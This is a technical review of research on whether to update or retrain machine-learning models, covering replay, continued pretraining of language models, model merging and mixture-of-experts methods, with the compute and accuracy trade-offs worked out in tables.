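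The number of examples needed to relearn an old question fell roughly as a power law in the number of times the network had practised it. The second question took longer to learn than the first and caused severe forgetting of it, but from the third question on, new questions became easier to learn. Choosing questions about different properties, such as colour and shape, almost eliminated this early interference. An experiment with only two tasks can therefore make continual learning look harder than it is later in a sequence.

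This doesn't directly shorten the run. In the tenth run, each old question received one eighteenth of the examples and the newest received half. If an old question needed more than a ninth as many examples as the newest, that old question determined how long the run had to be. All ten questions used the same 45,000 training images, so the archive did not grow. The results support a growing speed-up for related tasks that share their data, but the company's monthly subjects each bring new text.

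### When the old model is not free

*Same accuracy, twice as fast* doesn't count the compute used to train the old model, since that training is already done. This is reasonable if the owner needed that model anyway. Suppose the old model took one full-length run and the update takes half a run. The two models together then take 1.5 runs, compared with 2 for training both from scratch. But an owner who needs only the final model can wait for all the data and train once, using 1 run.

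Most evidence for faster warm starts comes from image classifiers that are small by current standards, and the remedies may not work as well in larger networks. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the test of training on half the data and then on all of it, with 100 passes in each stage. Penalties on the weights, including the one that pulls them towards their initial values, let most small networks beat fresh training. The penalties gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger image network, but shrink-and-perturb still worked well there and sometimes beat fresh training.

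## Continued pretraining of language models compared with starting again

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Continued pretraining trains the finished model further, mostly on new text. Unlike the warm starts in the last section, it skips most of the old data, so it saves compute even if the run doesn't stop early.

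A pretraining run usually raises the learning rate quickly to a peak and then lowers it slowly, often to a tenth of that peak. At such a low rate, the model adapts slowly to new text. Continued pretraining therefore usually raises the learning rate again and lowers it over the new run, while replaying some old text.

In compute-equivalent replay, old tokens replace some of the new ones, so the run stays the same length. With a budget of D tokens and a fraction r of old text in each batch, the model trains on r × D old tokens and (1 − r) × D new ones. If the company set r to 25% for a month's budget of 10 billion tokens, it would train on 2.5 billion old tokens and 7.5 billion new ones. To use all 10 billion new tokens at the same r, it would need a run of D/(1 − r), or about 13.3 billion tokens.

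### Two datasets in a row

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this recipe in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They used models with 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters, pretrained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English dataset. To test a mild shift in data, they continued training both models on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English dataset with many of the same kinds of source. To test a strong shift, they continued training the small model on 200 billion tokens of German web text. For comparison, they trained models from random weights on the Pile and the new dataset mixed together.

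The table gives each model's loss on unseen text. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a 0.01 increase in loss raises perplexity by about 1%.

| Model and new data | Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 billion, English | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Both datasets together | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
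| 405 million, English | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Both datasets together | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million, German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Both datasets together | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With replay, the continued models' average loss came within 0.02 of the reference model's in English and equalled it in German. But the continued models were always worse than the reference model on the old data and better on the new, so someone who cares mainly about the old data would still prefer the reference model.

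In the German run, 1% replay, or two billion tokens of old text, removed more than half of the forgetting. It cut the loss on the Pile from 3.56 to 2.83 and raised the loss on German by only 0.01.

On 13 standard benchmarks, the larger continued model averaged 47.7% and the reference model 48.0%. They differed most on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where the continued model scored 28.8% and the reference model 37.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the continued model had learned little of what this exam tests. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that both models had too little training for a reliable comparison on MMLU. They also ran each experiment only once.

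The English update processed 300 billion tokens, half as many as the reference run. For the larger model, that is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP instead of 3.5 × 10²². The German update used 40% as much compute as its reference run. These figures exclude the original model's training. With it included, an owner who needed an English model at both dates would process 600 billion tokens by continuing, a third fewer than the 900 billion required by retraining.

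Raising the learning rate caused part of the forgetting. When Ibrahim and colleagues raised it to its original peak and continued training on the original data, the Pile, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 before it recovered. When they continued on SlimPajama instead, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.35.

Their recipe also worked poorly when they trained on SlimPajama's sources one after another. They recommend updating a general-purpose model on a mixture of subjects where possible. The company's updates, with contracts one month and medical notes the next, are closer to training on one source at a time.

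### Four versions of one model

In *A Learning Rate Path Switching Training Paradigm for Version Updates*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained four successive versions of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding 10.5 billion tokens each time. The new tokens were always a random sample of the same mixture of web pages, books, code and other text.

By version 4, the retrained model and the continually trained one had processed the same 42 billion tokens, but the continually trained model's perplexity was 0.51 higher, up from a gap of 0.27 at version 2. The data had not shifted, so the learning rate is the likely cause. The learning rate must decay fully for a model to perform well at release, but this decay leaves the model in a worse state for the next update.

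One method keeps two copies of the model. The main copy always trains at the peak learning rate. For each release, a second copy branches off and trains on the last 60% of the new data while its learning rate falls. The main copy also trains on that 60%, so each update except the last takes 1.6 times as much compute as training on the new data once.

| | Retrained from scratch | Continued | Two copies |
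|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, version 2 | 20.84 | 21.11 | 20.13 |
| Perplexity, version 3 | 19.28 | 19.70 | 18.81 |
| Perplexity, version 4 | 18.36 | 18.87 | 18.09 |
| Total compute for four versions, in units | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |

The two-copy method beat retraining here, but this depended on the learning rate schedule. When the rate stayed high for longer, retraining reached a perplexity of 17.98 at version 4, slightly better than the two-copy method's 18.08.

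For N versions, the method takes 1.6 × N − 0.6 units. The company would need 18.6 units by December, compared with 78 for full retraining. However, the method uses no replay, and it was tested on random samples of one mixture, which is a weak test of forgetting. The company would probably have to add replay to keep the model's knowledge of contracts.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried a similar approach on three random parts of SlimPajama, each with 100 billion tokens. They held the learning rate constant across all three and lowered it only to finish a model for release. The loss was about the same as when they repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, and the developer didn't have to know the length of each run in advance. They also describe how DeepSeek-AI took an earlier checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2, saved before the learning rate was lowered, and trained it on six trillion more tokens with 30%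 replay. The new model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

### A decade of web crawls

*TiC-LM* covers far more updates, with 114 monthly web crawls up to July 2024. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a model with three billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, then updated it on each of the other 113 in turn. The larger budget allowed 2.9 billion tokens per update, for a total of 440 billion including the first crawl. They compared the results with their seven retrained models, spaced about two years apart.

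The researchers tested the models on unseen pages from each crawl. The table shows the loss relative to the last retrained model, from July 2024, so a negative number is better than that model's result. "Older crawls" are those from before a model's latest update. For the retrained series, they used the most recent model available at the time.

| Method | Tokens | Older crawls | Current crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
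| Continued, no replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Equal replay of all crawls | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Half old, half new | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half old, half new, falling peak | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Half old, half new, falling peak | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Seven retrained models | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

The best overall method drew half of each update's training data from the new crawl and half from all the earlier ones, and lowered the peak learning rate with each update. With 440 billion tokens, it nearly matched the retrained series on older crawls while using 2.6 times less compute. It beat the series on current crawls, partly because the latest retrained model could be almost two years old.

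The final continual model had seen 440 billion tokens, though, twice as many as the last retrained model. When both had seen 220 billion, the retrained model was better, by about 0.03 in log-perplexity (3% in perplexity) on older crawls. Continued pretraining saved compute by avoiding the training of seven separate models, and some of the saved compute went into longer training.

Without replay, the model did best on the current crawl but forgot the older ones. In the 220-billion-token runs, making 10% of the training data old text cut the excess loss on older crawls from 0.072 to 0.039 and raised the loss on the current crawl by only 0.002. Increasing the share of old text to 50% cut the excess to 0.024, and increasing it to 90% hardly reduced it further.

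EWC, which restrains changes to important weights, reduced the excess loss on older crawls from 0.082 to 0.055 in the larger runs. Learning without Forgetting, which uses a frozen copy of the old model, had almost no effect. Both methods took about 30% more processor time.

Equal replay of all crawls worked poorly because the share of new text kept shrinking. By the last update, the newest crawl received 1/114 of the token budget, or about 26 million tokens, compared with 1.5 billion under the half-and-half rule. Garg and colleagues had recommended equal replay for models of images and captions, but their experiments had about a tenth as many updates.

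### How often the owner would have retrained

The factor of 2.6 depends on the choice of seven retrained models. Under the same rule, a retrained model uses between 110 and 220 billion tokens, or 165 billion on average over all the crawls, so retraining after every crawl would take

114 × 165 billion ≈ 18.8 trillion tokens

This is about 43 times as much as the 440-billion-token continual run, which also produces a model after every crawl.

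| Models retrained from scratch | Total tokens | Compared with the continual run |
|---|---|---|
| First and last crawl only | 330 billion | 0.75 times |
| First, middle and last | 495 billion | 1.1 times |
| Seven, about every two years | 1.16 trillion | 2.6 times |
| After every crawl | 18.8 trillion | 43 times |

Retraining from scratch only once in the eleven years, at the end, would have used a quarter less compute than the continual run and still produced a good final model. With one more retraining in the middle, the two approaches use about the same compute. The case for continued pretraining in *TiC-LM* therefore depends mostly on how valuable it is to have a more recent model in the years between retrainings.

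### Subjects that change slowly and quickly

A web crawl mixes many subjects, and replay affects them differently. The researchers also tested the models on answers from question-and-answer sites and on the manuals of two software libraries, NumPy (from 1995) and PyTorch (from 2016). The next table shows the loss on material from around the time of each model's latest update, for runs with 440 billion tokens and no falling peak. It uses the same relative scale as before.

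| Subject | No replay | Half old, half new | Equal replay | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy manual | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Programming answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manual | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

Replay helped with mathematics and NumPy, for which the older crawls contain much useful text. It hurt with programming answers and especially with PyTorch, because crawls from before 2016 contain nothing about the library and replaying them leaves less training for newer text. Even the retrained series did worse on PyTorch than the model without replay, because it also weighted all years equally.

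No single share of replayed data suits every subject, so the researchers suggest about half as a compromise. A developer with well-separated subjects could instead choose a share for each, replaying more old mathematics and less old programming advice.

On 22 standard tasks that test general abilities and don't depend on dates, the last retrained model averaged 50.6%, slightly above the best continual model's 50.1%. The continual model had scored 48.5% after the first crawl. Training it from that point on the other 113 crawls mixed together gave 49.9%, so mixing the later data didn't close the gap either. The heavy early training on text from 2013 may be part of the reason.

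### How far to raise the learning rate

Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate to its original peak, but in *TiC-LM* the best peak for the current crawl was one-thirtieth of the original. Raising the peak to a third of the original nearly tripled the excess loss on older crawls, from 0.072 to 0.197.

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, used an even lower learning rate. They took a model with 15 billion parameters, already pretrained on eight trillion tokens, and trained it on another 300 billion. The best schedule started at the final learning rate from pretraining and fell to a hundredth of it. The model was less accurate when they raised the rate first. Most of their data came from the sources used in pretraining, so the model also had less to adapt to.

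The size of the update probably explains much of the disagreement. The English update in Ibrahim and colleagues' test was as large as the original run. Parmar and colleagues' update was less than 4% of the size of their original run, and in *TiC-LM*'s smaller runs each update was less than 1% of the initial training. A high learning rate changes the weights a lot, and a short update may not have enough data to repair the damage.

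If that is right, the company should change its learning rate schedule over the year. Its February update is as large as all its earlier training, but its December update is only about an eleventh of the training before it. A peak learning rate that works in February may cause unnecessary forgetting in December.

### Updating released models

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took six models with one to eight billion parameters, all released by other organisations, and continued pretraining each one on educational web pages crawled after its original data ended. They then tested each model on questions drawn from daily news about events before and after that date.

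Five of the six models improved on the later events, and five also improved on the earlier ones. Every model's average score on 13 general tasks stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. A carefully filtered set of six billion tokens worked about as well as a broader set of 40 billion. Six billion tokens adds 0.14% to the about 4.2 trillion used to pretrain OLMo 2 7B.

The models received no deliberate replay, but only 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. Öncel and colleagues argue that the pages repeated from earlier crawls acted as replay. A company whose monthly texts don't overlap wouldn't get this benefit.

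*TiC-LM* also kept pages that reappeared in later crawls and still found substantial forgetting without replay. The two results may differ because *TiC-LM* mainly tested how well a model predicts every token of an old page, including its style and format. Its models without replay stayed competitive at predicting names in Wikipedia passages, which tests factual knowledge more directly.

A model can also forget individual facts while its average score stays stable. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, OLMo 2 7B changed from wrong to right on 26.0% of all answers and from right to wrong on 9.3%, a net gain of 16.7 percentage points. Some of these changes may be guesses that happened to flip.

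The gains varied widely between models and tended to be smaller in those with more pretraining tokens per parameter, although the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was an exception. Öncel and colleagues caution that the models also differ in design and data. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. Researchers pretrained 100-million-parameter models on different amounts of text, then continued training them on computer code. The models with more pretraining started with a lower loss on code but improved less with each further token of it.

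A model with very long pretraining is a good starting point for a short update, but its advantage may shrink over a long update. Öncel and colleagues compared each updated model with the model it came from, so their results don't show whether a model trained from scratch on the old and new text would have done better.

### More replay or a larger model

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares using extra compute for replay with using it for a larger model. The researchers trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. They added replayed text without reducing the amount of new text, so 25% replay takes 1.33 times as much compute per new token as training without replay, and 50% replay takes twice as much.

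With 50% replay, the model with 560 million parameters ended with a loss of about 3.0 across the three languages, compared with about 3.3 without replay. A model with 1.1 billion parameters and no replay came close to the smaller model's result with replay. The two used about the same compute for each new token, because the larger model had twice the parameters and replay doubled the number of tokens the smaller one processed. After training, the smaller model needs about half as many operations for each answer.

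The comparison changed when the researchers fitted curves to the results for all four model sizes. Adding 25% replay was a better use of compute than enlarging the model, but increasing replay from 25% to 50% was a worse use, at least for the larger models. With compute-equivalent replay, the developer gives up new text instead of buying more compute. Even so, the first portion of replay helped the most in both kinds of experiment.

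The researchers also added a step called Reptile, which adds almost no computation. After every 500 batches, it moves the weights nine tenths of the way back to their values before those batches. In theory, this favours changes that help with several batches over changes that help with one and harm another. With Reptile and 25% replay, the six-billion-parameter model averaged 76.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on all three languages together. The researchers call this result unexpected, and the replayed text also gave the continual model extra training.

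In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise rate replay as competitive at the scale of pretraining, despite the storage it requires.

### How much the earlier training is worth

A developer deciding whether to reuse a model needs to know how much training this would save. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called equivalent pre-training compute, which is the compute a model starting from random weights would need to reach the old model's loss on the new data.

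To estimate it, they first train small models from scratch on the new data and fit a curve that relates loss L to compute C:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−γ)

Here L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and γ come from the fit. They then measure the old model's loss on the new data, L_init, and solve for the compute:

C_pre = (a / (L_init − L₀))^(1/γ)

They applied this to a standard model with eight billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with three billion. They planned to continue training both on 55 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code.

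| | Standard model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in original pretraining | 6 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Equivalent compute, in FLOP | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Compute for the planned update, in FLOP | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Equivalent tokens of new data | about 18 billion | about 99 billion |

The last row gives the equivalent compute in tokens, converted at the same rate as the planned update. By this measure, the standard model's six trillion tokens of pretraining were equivalent to only about 18 billion tokens of the new mixture, or 0.3% as many.

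The measure assumes that the equivalent compute can be added to the update's compute. If so, training a model from scratch to the updated standard model's loss would take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and reusing the old model would save a quarter of that. For the mixture-of-experts model, reuse would save nearly two thirds.

These estimates are uncertain because Zhou and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 100 million and 500 million parameters, then extended it to much larger ones, and because the formula magnifies small errors. If γ were 0.1, a 10% error in the gap between L_init and L₀ would change the equivalent compute by a factor of about 2.6. The measure also includes only the loss on the new mixture. A model trained from scratch on 18 billion tokens of that mixture would lack most of what the old model had learned from six trillion tokens of other text.

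Zhou and colleagues use the measure to choose the learning rate and batch size of an update, and their tests mainly show that earlier training shouldn't be ignored. Treating the update as a fresh run lowered the average benchmark score by 0.9 points for the standard model and 1.7 for the other, while counting all the original pretraining in full lowered it by only 0.2 and 0.1 points. A rough estimate of the old model's worth may therefore be enough for choosing these settings, but a developer deciding whether to retrain would still need to compare updating and retraining directly on both old and new text.

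## Adding skills to a finished language model

A pretrained language model only continues text. To make it follow instructions, developers fine-tune it on example requests with good answers. Fine-tuning takes far less data than pretraining, but a developer who later wants to add a skill faces the same choice between updating the model and retraining it.

A developer can fine-tune the finished model on the new skill alone, or start again from the pretrained model and train it on the old and new examples together. The developer can also train a separate copy of the pretrained model on the new skill and merge that copy with the finished model.

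In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared the three routes. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 275,464 general instructions, then taught it to understand scientific papers, refuse harmful requests or write code.

### Training steps for each route

G is the number of training steps in one pass over the general data, and D is the number in one pass over the new data. At 128 examples per step, G is about 2,152, and D is about 479 for the 61,349 science examples. Training used two passes, which doubles every count below but leaves the ratios unchanged.

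A developer doesn't know in advance how much new data to use. The model may learn the new skill poorly if there is too little, and too much can damage its general skills. Suppose the developer tries n different amounts, D₁ to Dₙ, and keeps the best model.

| Route | Steps for one run on all the new data | Steps for n attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | D | D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ |
| Retraining | G + D | n × G + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ |
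| Training separately and merging | D | D |

Merging needs only one training run because the developer sets the influence of the new data afterwards. The main method that Morrison and colleagues used is called task arithmetic:

τ = θ_D − θ_pre

θ_final = θ_G + ω × τ

Here θ_pre is the weights of the pretrained model, θ_D the weights after training on the new skill alone, and θ_G the weights of the finished general model. The difference τ is called a task vector, and ω, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to add. Trying another value of ω takes one addition per weight and a round of testing.

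The two-weight model from the first section shows a limit of this method. Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, training on task 1 gives a = 1 and b = 1, while training a separate copy on task 2 gives a = 2 and b = 0. The task vector is (2, 0), and adding ω times this vector to the task 1 model gives the merged model a = 1 + 2ω and b = 1. Its output is 2 + 2ω on task 1 and 1 + 2ω on task 2, but both outputs should be 2. No value of ω corrects both, because solving both tasks requires b = 0 and adding the task vector leaves b at 1.

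In the science experiment, the researchers tried five amounts of data for further fine-tuning and retraining, and five values of ω for merging. From each group, they chose the model that scored highest on separate science questions. The general score is the average of five tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, truthfulness and open-ended writing.

| | General score | Science score | Training steps |
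|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49.9 | 27.9 | – |
| Further fine-tuning | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| Retraining | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Merging | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 |

Further fine-tuning raised science scores the most but lowered the general score by about a third. Around 70% of that loss came from the writing test, which fell from 74.2 to 17.0. Merging raised science scores about as much as retraining did and lowered the general score by 2.8 points.

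### The cost of searching for a data mixture

By these figures, retraining takes about 25 times as many steps as merging. Most of that gap comes from the search, because each of the five retraining runs repeats the whole general dataset. The general data account for 10,760 of the 11,766 steps. A single retraining run on all the data takes about 2,630 steps, or 5.5 times as many as merging.

The same calculation for all three skills gives the following.

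| New skill | Merging | Five retraining runs | One retraining run | One retraining run compared with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 479 | 11,766 | 2,631 | 5.5 times |
| Refusing harmful requests | 517 | 12,311 | 2,669 | 5.2 times |
| Coding | 1,223 | 14,429 | 3,375 | 2.8 times |

For a single run, the ratio is 1 + G/D. Merging therefore saves the largest share of steps when the new dataset is small compared with the old one. It would save only half the steps if the two were the same size.

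Without the search, merging has no advantage over further fine-tuning in training steps, because one run on all the science data takes the same 479 steps. The remaining reason to choose merging over further fine-tuning is that it preserves general skills.

How much of the search to count depends on whether the developer already knows a good mixture. One who does needs a single retraining run, and others could search with a smaller model. Merging can also work without a search. Morrison and colleagues found that setting ω to D/G worked well when they had no separate questions for choosing ω. This gives about 0.22 for science and 0.57 for coding.

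The results of merging also depend on the choice of ω. When the researchers chose each model by its average improvement on general and new skills, instead of by science alone, merging kept the general score intact but raised the science score less. Merging improved science by 26% and coding by 33%, about two thirds of the 39% and 51% gains from retraining. For refusing harmful requests, the gains were nearly equal, at 89% for merging and 90% for retraining.

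Another merging method, WiSE-FT, starts from the finished model. The developer fine-tunes it further and then keeps only part of the change. This damaged general skills more than task arithmetic did. Mixing an equal amount of general data into the science training reduced the damage and improved the science score. Unlike task arithmetic, WiSE-FT doesn't need the pretrained weights, which some developers never release.

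### Several skills in one merge

Once a developer has a task vector for each skill, adding them all to the general model takes no further training, so Morrison and colleagues list the three-skill merge at zero steps. That count excludes the 479 + 517 + 1,223 = 2,219 steps it took to train the three separate models.

If the skills arrive in the order science, refusals, coding, and the developer needs a current model after each, retraining once per arrival takes 2,631, then 3,148, then 4,371 steps. The total of 10,150 steps is 4.6 times as many as merging takes.

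The merged model's performance was uneven, though. In the table, "Harmless requests" is the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered.

| | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Further fine-tuning | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retraining | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
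| Merging | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

The merged model scored slightly lower on science than the model with no science training. Adding the science vector alone had raised the general model's score to 34.8. Adding only the refusal and coding vectors lowered it to 18.8, so those two seem to interfere with the model's existing science ability. TIES and DARE, two merging methods that drop part of each task vector to reduce such conflicts, gave science scores of 28.0 and 24.7.

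The merged model answered 93% of harmless requests, while the retrained model refused most of them. But the merged model was also less reliable at refusing harmful requests, so part of the difference may be because the refusal training had a weaker effect on it.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied how the result changes with the number of merged models. They trained specialists in nine subjects, using base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tested 10,866 merges. The average loss followed this formula:

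L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists merged, L∞ is the loss approached as k grows, and A and b are fitted constants. Merging with equal weights averages the task vectors, so the random differences between specialists partly cancel and the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/k. To a good approximation, the expected loss falls with the variance. Merging six of the nine specialists was typically enough to get 90% of the total improvement.

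Merging nine specialist models took less than an hour of processor time even at the largest model size, not counting the time spent training them. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that the merged models approached the loss of models fine-tuned on all the subjects together.

Adding specialists to a merge shrinks each one's share, which can cause losses in individual skills that an average score hides. In one test, the researchers merged five specialists based on Llama 3.1 8B. The average score over all benchmarks was 41.1% for single specialists and 46.9% for the five-way merge. The next table compares that merge with the best single specialist on each benchmark.

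| Test | Best specialist | All five merged |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 67.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.8% | 27.2% |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 54.5% | 25.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 81.6% | 42.8% |

The merged model has a better average because each specialist does poorly outside its own subject. A user who needs competition mathematics would still be much better off with the mathematics specialist.

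### BAR: separate experts behind a router

A developer can avoid this dilution by keeping the specialists' weights separate inside one larger model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), adding mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished seven-billion-parameter model.

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention part and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. BAR gives each subject its own set of feed-forward networks, called an expert, and the subjects share the rest of the model. The procedure has five steps.

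1. The developer copies the finished model's feed-forward networks into an "anchor" expert and freezes them, to preserve the general skills.
2. For each subject, the developer places a new expert beside the anchor and trains this two-expert model separately from the other subjects. The new expert starts from the pretrained weights. All four subjects use fine-tuning on examples. Mathematics and code also get mid-training beforehand, which is continued pretraining on up to 50 billion tokens of specialised text, and reinforcement learning afterwards, which rewards answers that a program can check.
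3. The shared layers stay frozen during mid-training. Fine-tuning also changes the layers that read tokens in and write them out, and reinforcement learning changes all the shared layers.
4. The developer puts the anchor and the four new experts into one model. The shared layers now differ between the separately trained models, so the developer averages them.
5. The developer freezes everything except the router, a small layer that decides how much weight each expert gets for each token, and trains it on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

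The gradual unfreezing in step 3 matters because tool use requires new special tokens. An expert that couldn't change the input and output layers scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 for one that could.

Morrison and colleagues tested the models on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score is the average of the seven category scores, four of which appear here.

| Method | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
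|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Averaging all weights, with mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| Continual post-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 93.1 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

Continual post-training applies further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the model, one new subject at a time. BAR scored 3.8 points higher than this method and 1.3 points higher than retraining without mid-training. Part of that lead probably comes from more training, since BAR's experts received extra mathematics and code text in mid-training and neither baseline did. Full retraining, which also included that text, scored 1.4 points higher than BAR.

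The code score accounts for that whole difference. BAR scores 49.9 on code, 9.7 points below the fully retrained model's 59.6, which lowers BAR's average over the seven categories by 1.4 points. Across the other six categories, BAR's gains and losses roughly cancel.

The code expert scored 50.4 before the merge, so merging caused little of the code gap. The weakness must come from training the code expert separately. The joint run may have learned more about code because it also trained on mathematics, or because it updated every layer during mid-training.

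Simple averaging of all the weights produced a useless model after mid-training, with an overall score of 6.5, compared with 36.9 without mid-training. This is probably because long training moves the specialists' weights too far apart for averaging to work. *Merge to Learn* used much shorter training runs.

Keeping the experts separate also makes later upgrades easier. When the researchers replaced an older code expert with one trained on better data, the combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. They had to retrain only the code expert and the router. With full retraining, the same upgrade would require training on every subject again and perhaps searching for a new data mixture.

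BAR's general skills declined even though its anchor was frozen. Its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, and most of that drop had occurred by the time the model contained mathematics and code. The fully retrained model lost about half as much.

### Old data in the experts' training

With BAR, the developer still needs the old data, because each expert's fine-tuning mixes new examples with general ones from the original model's training. Without the general examples, the mathematics expert's overall score fell from 36.8 to 25.8, even though the anchor expert was still in the model.

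This repetition reduces the saving. Suppose each subject has d fine-tuning examples, every expert also trains on g general examples, and k subjects arrive one after another. Training the experts then processes

k × (g + d)

examples, while retraining after every arrival processes

k × g + d × k(k + 1)/2

If g equals d, four subjects take 8 units of training with experts and 14 with retraining. Without the general examples, they would take 4 and 10. The training needed for experts still grows linearly with k, but experts can save only a modest amount of training when few subjects arrive.

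### From training cost to serving cost

Each expert that BAR adds makes the model larger. If the feed-forward networks hold about 60% of the weights, as is typical for this kind of model, each subject adds roughly 4.2 billion parameters to the original seven billion. With the anchor and four subjects, the model has nearly 24 billion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models normally use only a few experts for each token, but BAR needs all five of its experts to reach its overall score of 49.1. The score drops to 48.2 with four experts active and to 38.8 with two, which is well below the 45.3 of continual post-training. Using all five takes about 3.4 times as much computation per token as the original model.

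This extra cost eventually outweighs the training that BAR saves. Suppose BAR spares the developer one repeat of a mid-training run on 50 billion tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, that run would take

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Answering a user needs only the forward pass, so the 16.8 billion added parameters require about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ extra operations per token. After about 62 billion tokens, these extra operations equal the operations saved in training. A service with a million conversations a day, each of 2,000 tokens, would process that many tokens in about a month.

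A model with few users may never reach that point, but it still needs enough memory for all the experts. The developer also cannot replace the anchor without retraining every expert, so a developer who moves to a better base model each year would have to retrain them all each time.

### MeMo: merging what models know

The methods so far mostly add skills, but Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested merging on factual knowledge in *MEMO*. In their system, MeMo, a language model turns a collection of documents into hundreds of thousands of questions and answers, and a smaller "memory" model then trains on them. To answer a user, a larger model that never changes breaks the request into simpler questions, sends them to the memory model and combines the answers.

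The merging experiment used ten long books and film scripts, divided into two collections with about 640,000 question-answer pairs each. Training a 14-billion-parameter memory model on one collection took about 24 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). When the second collection arrives, the developer can train another memory model on it alone and merge the two models, which brings the total to 48 GPU-hours. Retraining on both collections instead adds 48 GPU-hours to the first 24, for a total of 72.

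| | Merging | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours after two collections | 48 | 72 |
| GPU-hours after ten collections, projected | 240 | 1,320 |
| Accuracy with Qwen2.5-32B asking the questions | 15.8% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash asking the questions | 34.5% | 53.6% |

Merging reduced training compute by a third but lost more than a third of the accuracy. The projected reduction in compute for ten collections is 5.5-fold, but that figure is calculated from the formula for repeated retraining. The researchers merged only two models, so the accuracy after ten merges is unknown.

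Even the 15.8% is optimistic, because Quek and colleagues tried 14 ways of merging and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test questions. The worst scored 7.9%. The best used TIES and kept only the largest 30% of the changes in each task vector. Keeping 50% or 70% lowered the accuracy to about 12%, which suggests that the changes for the two collections conflict.

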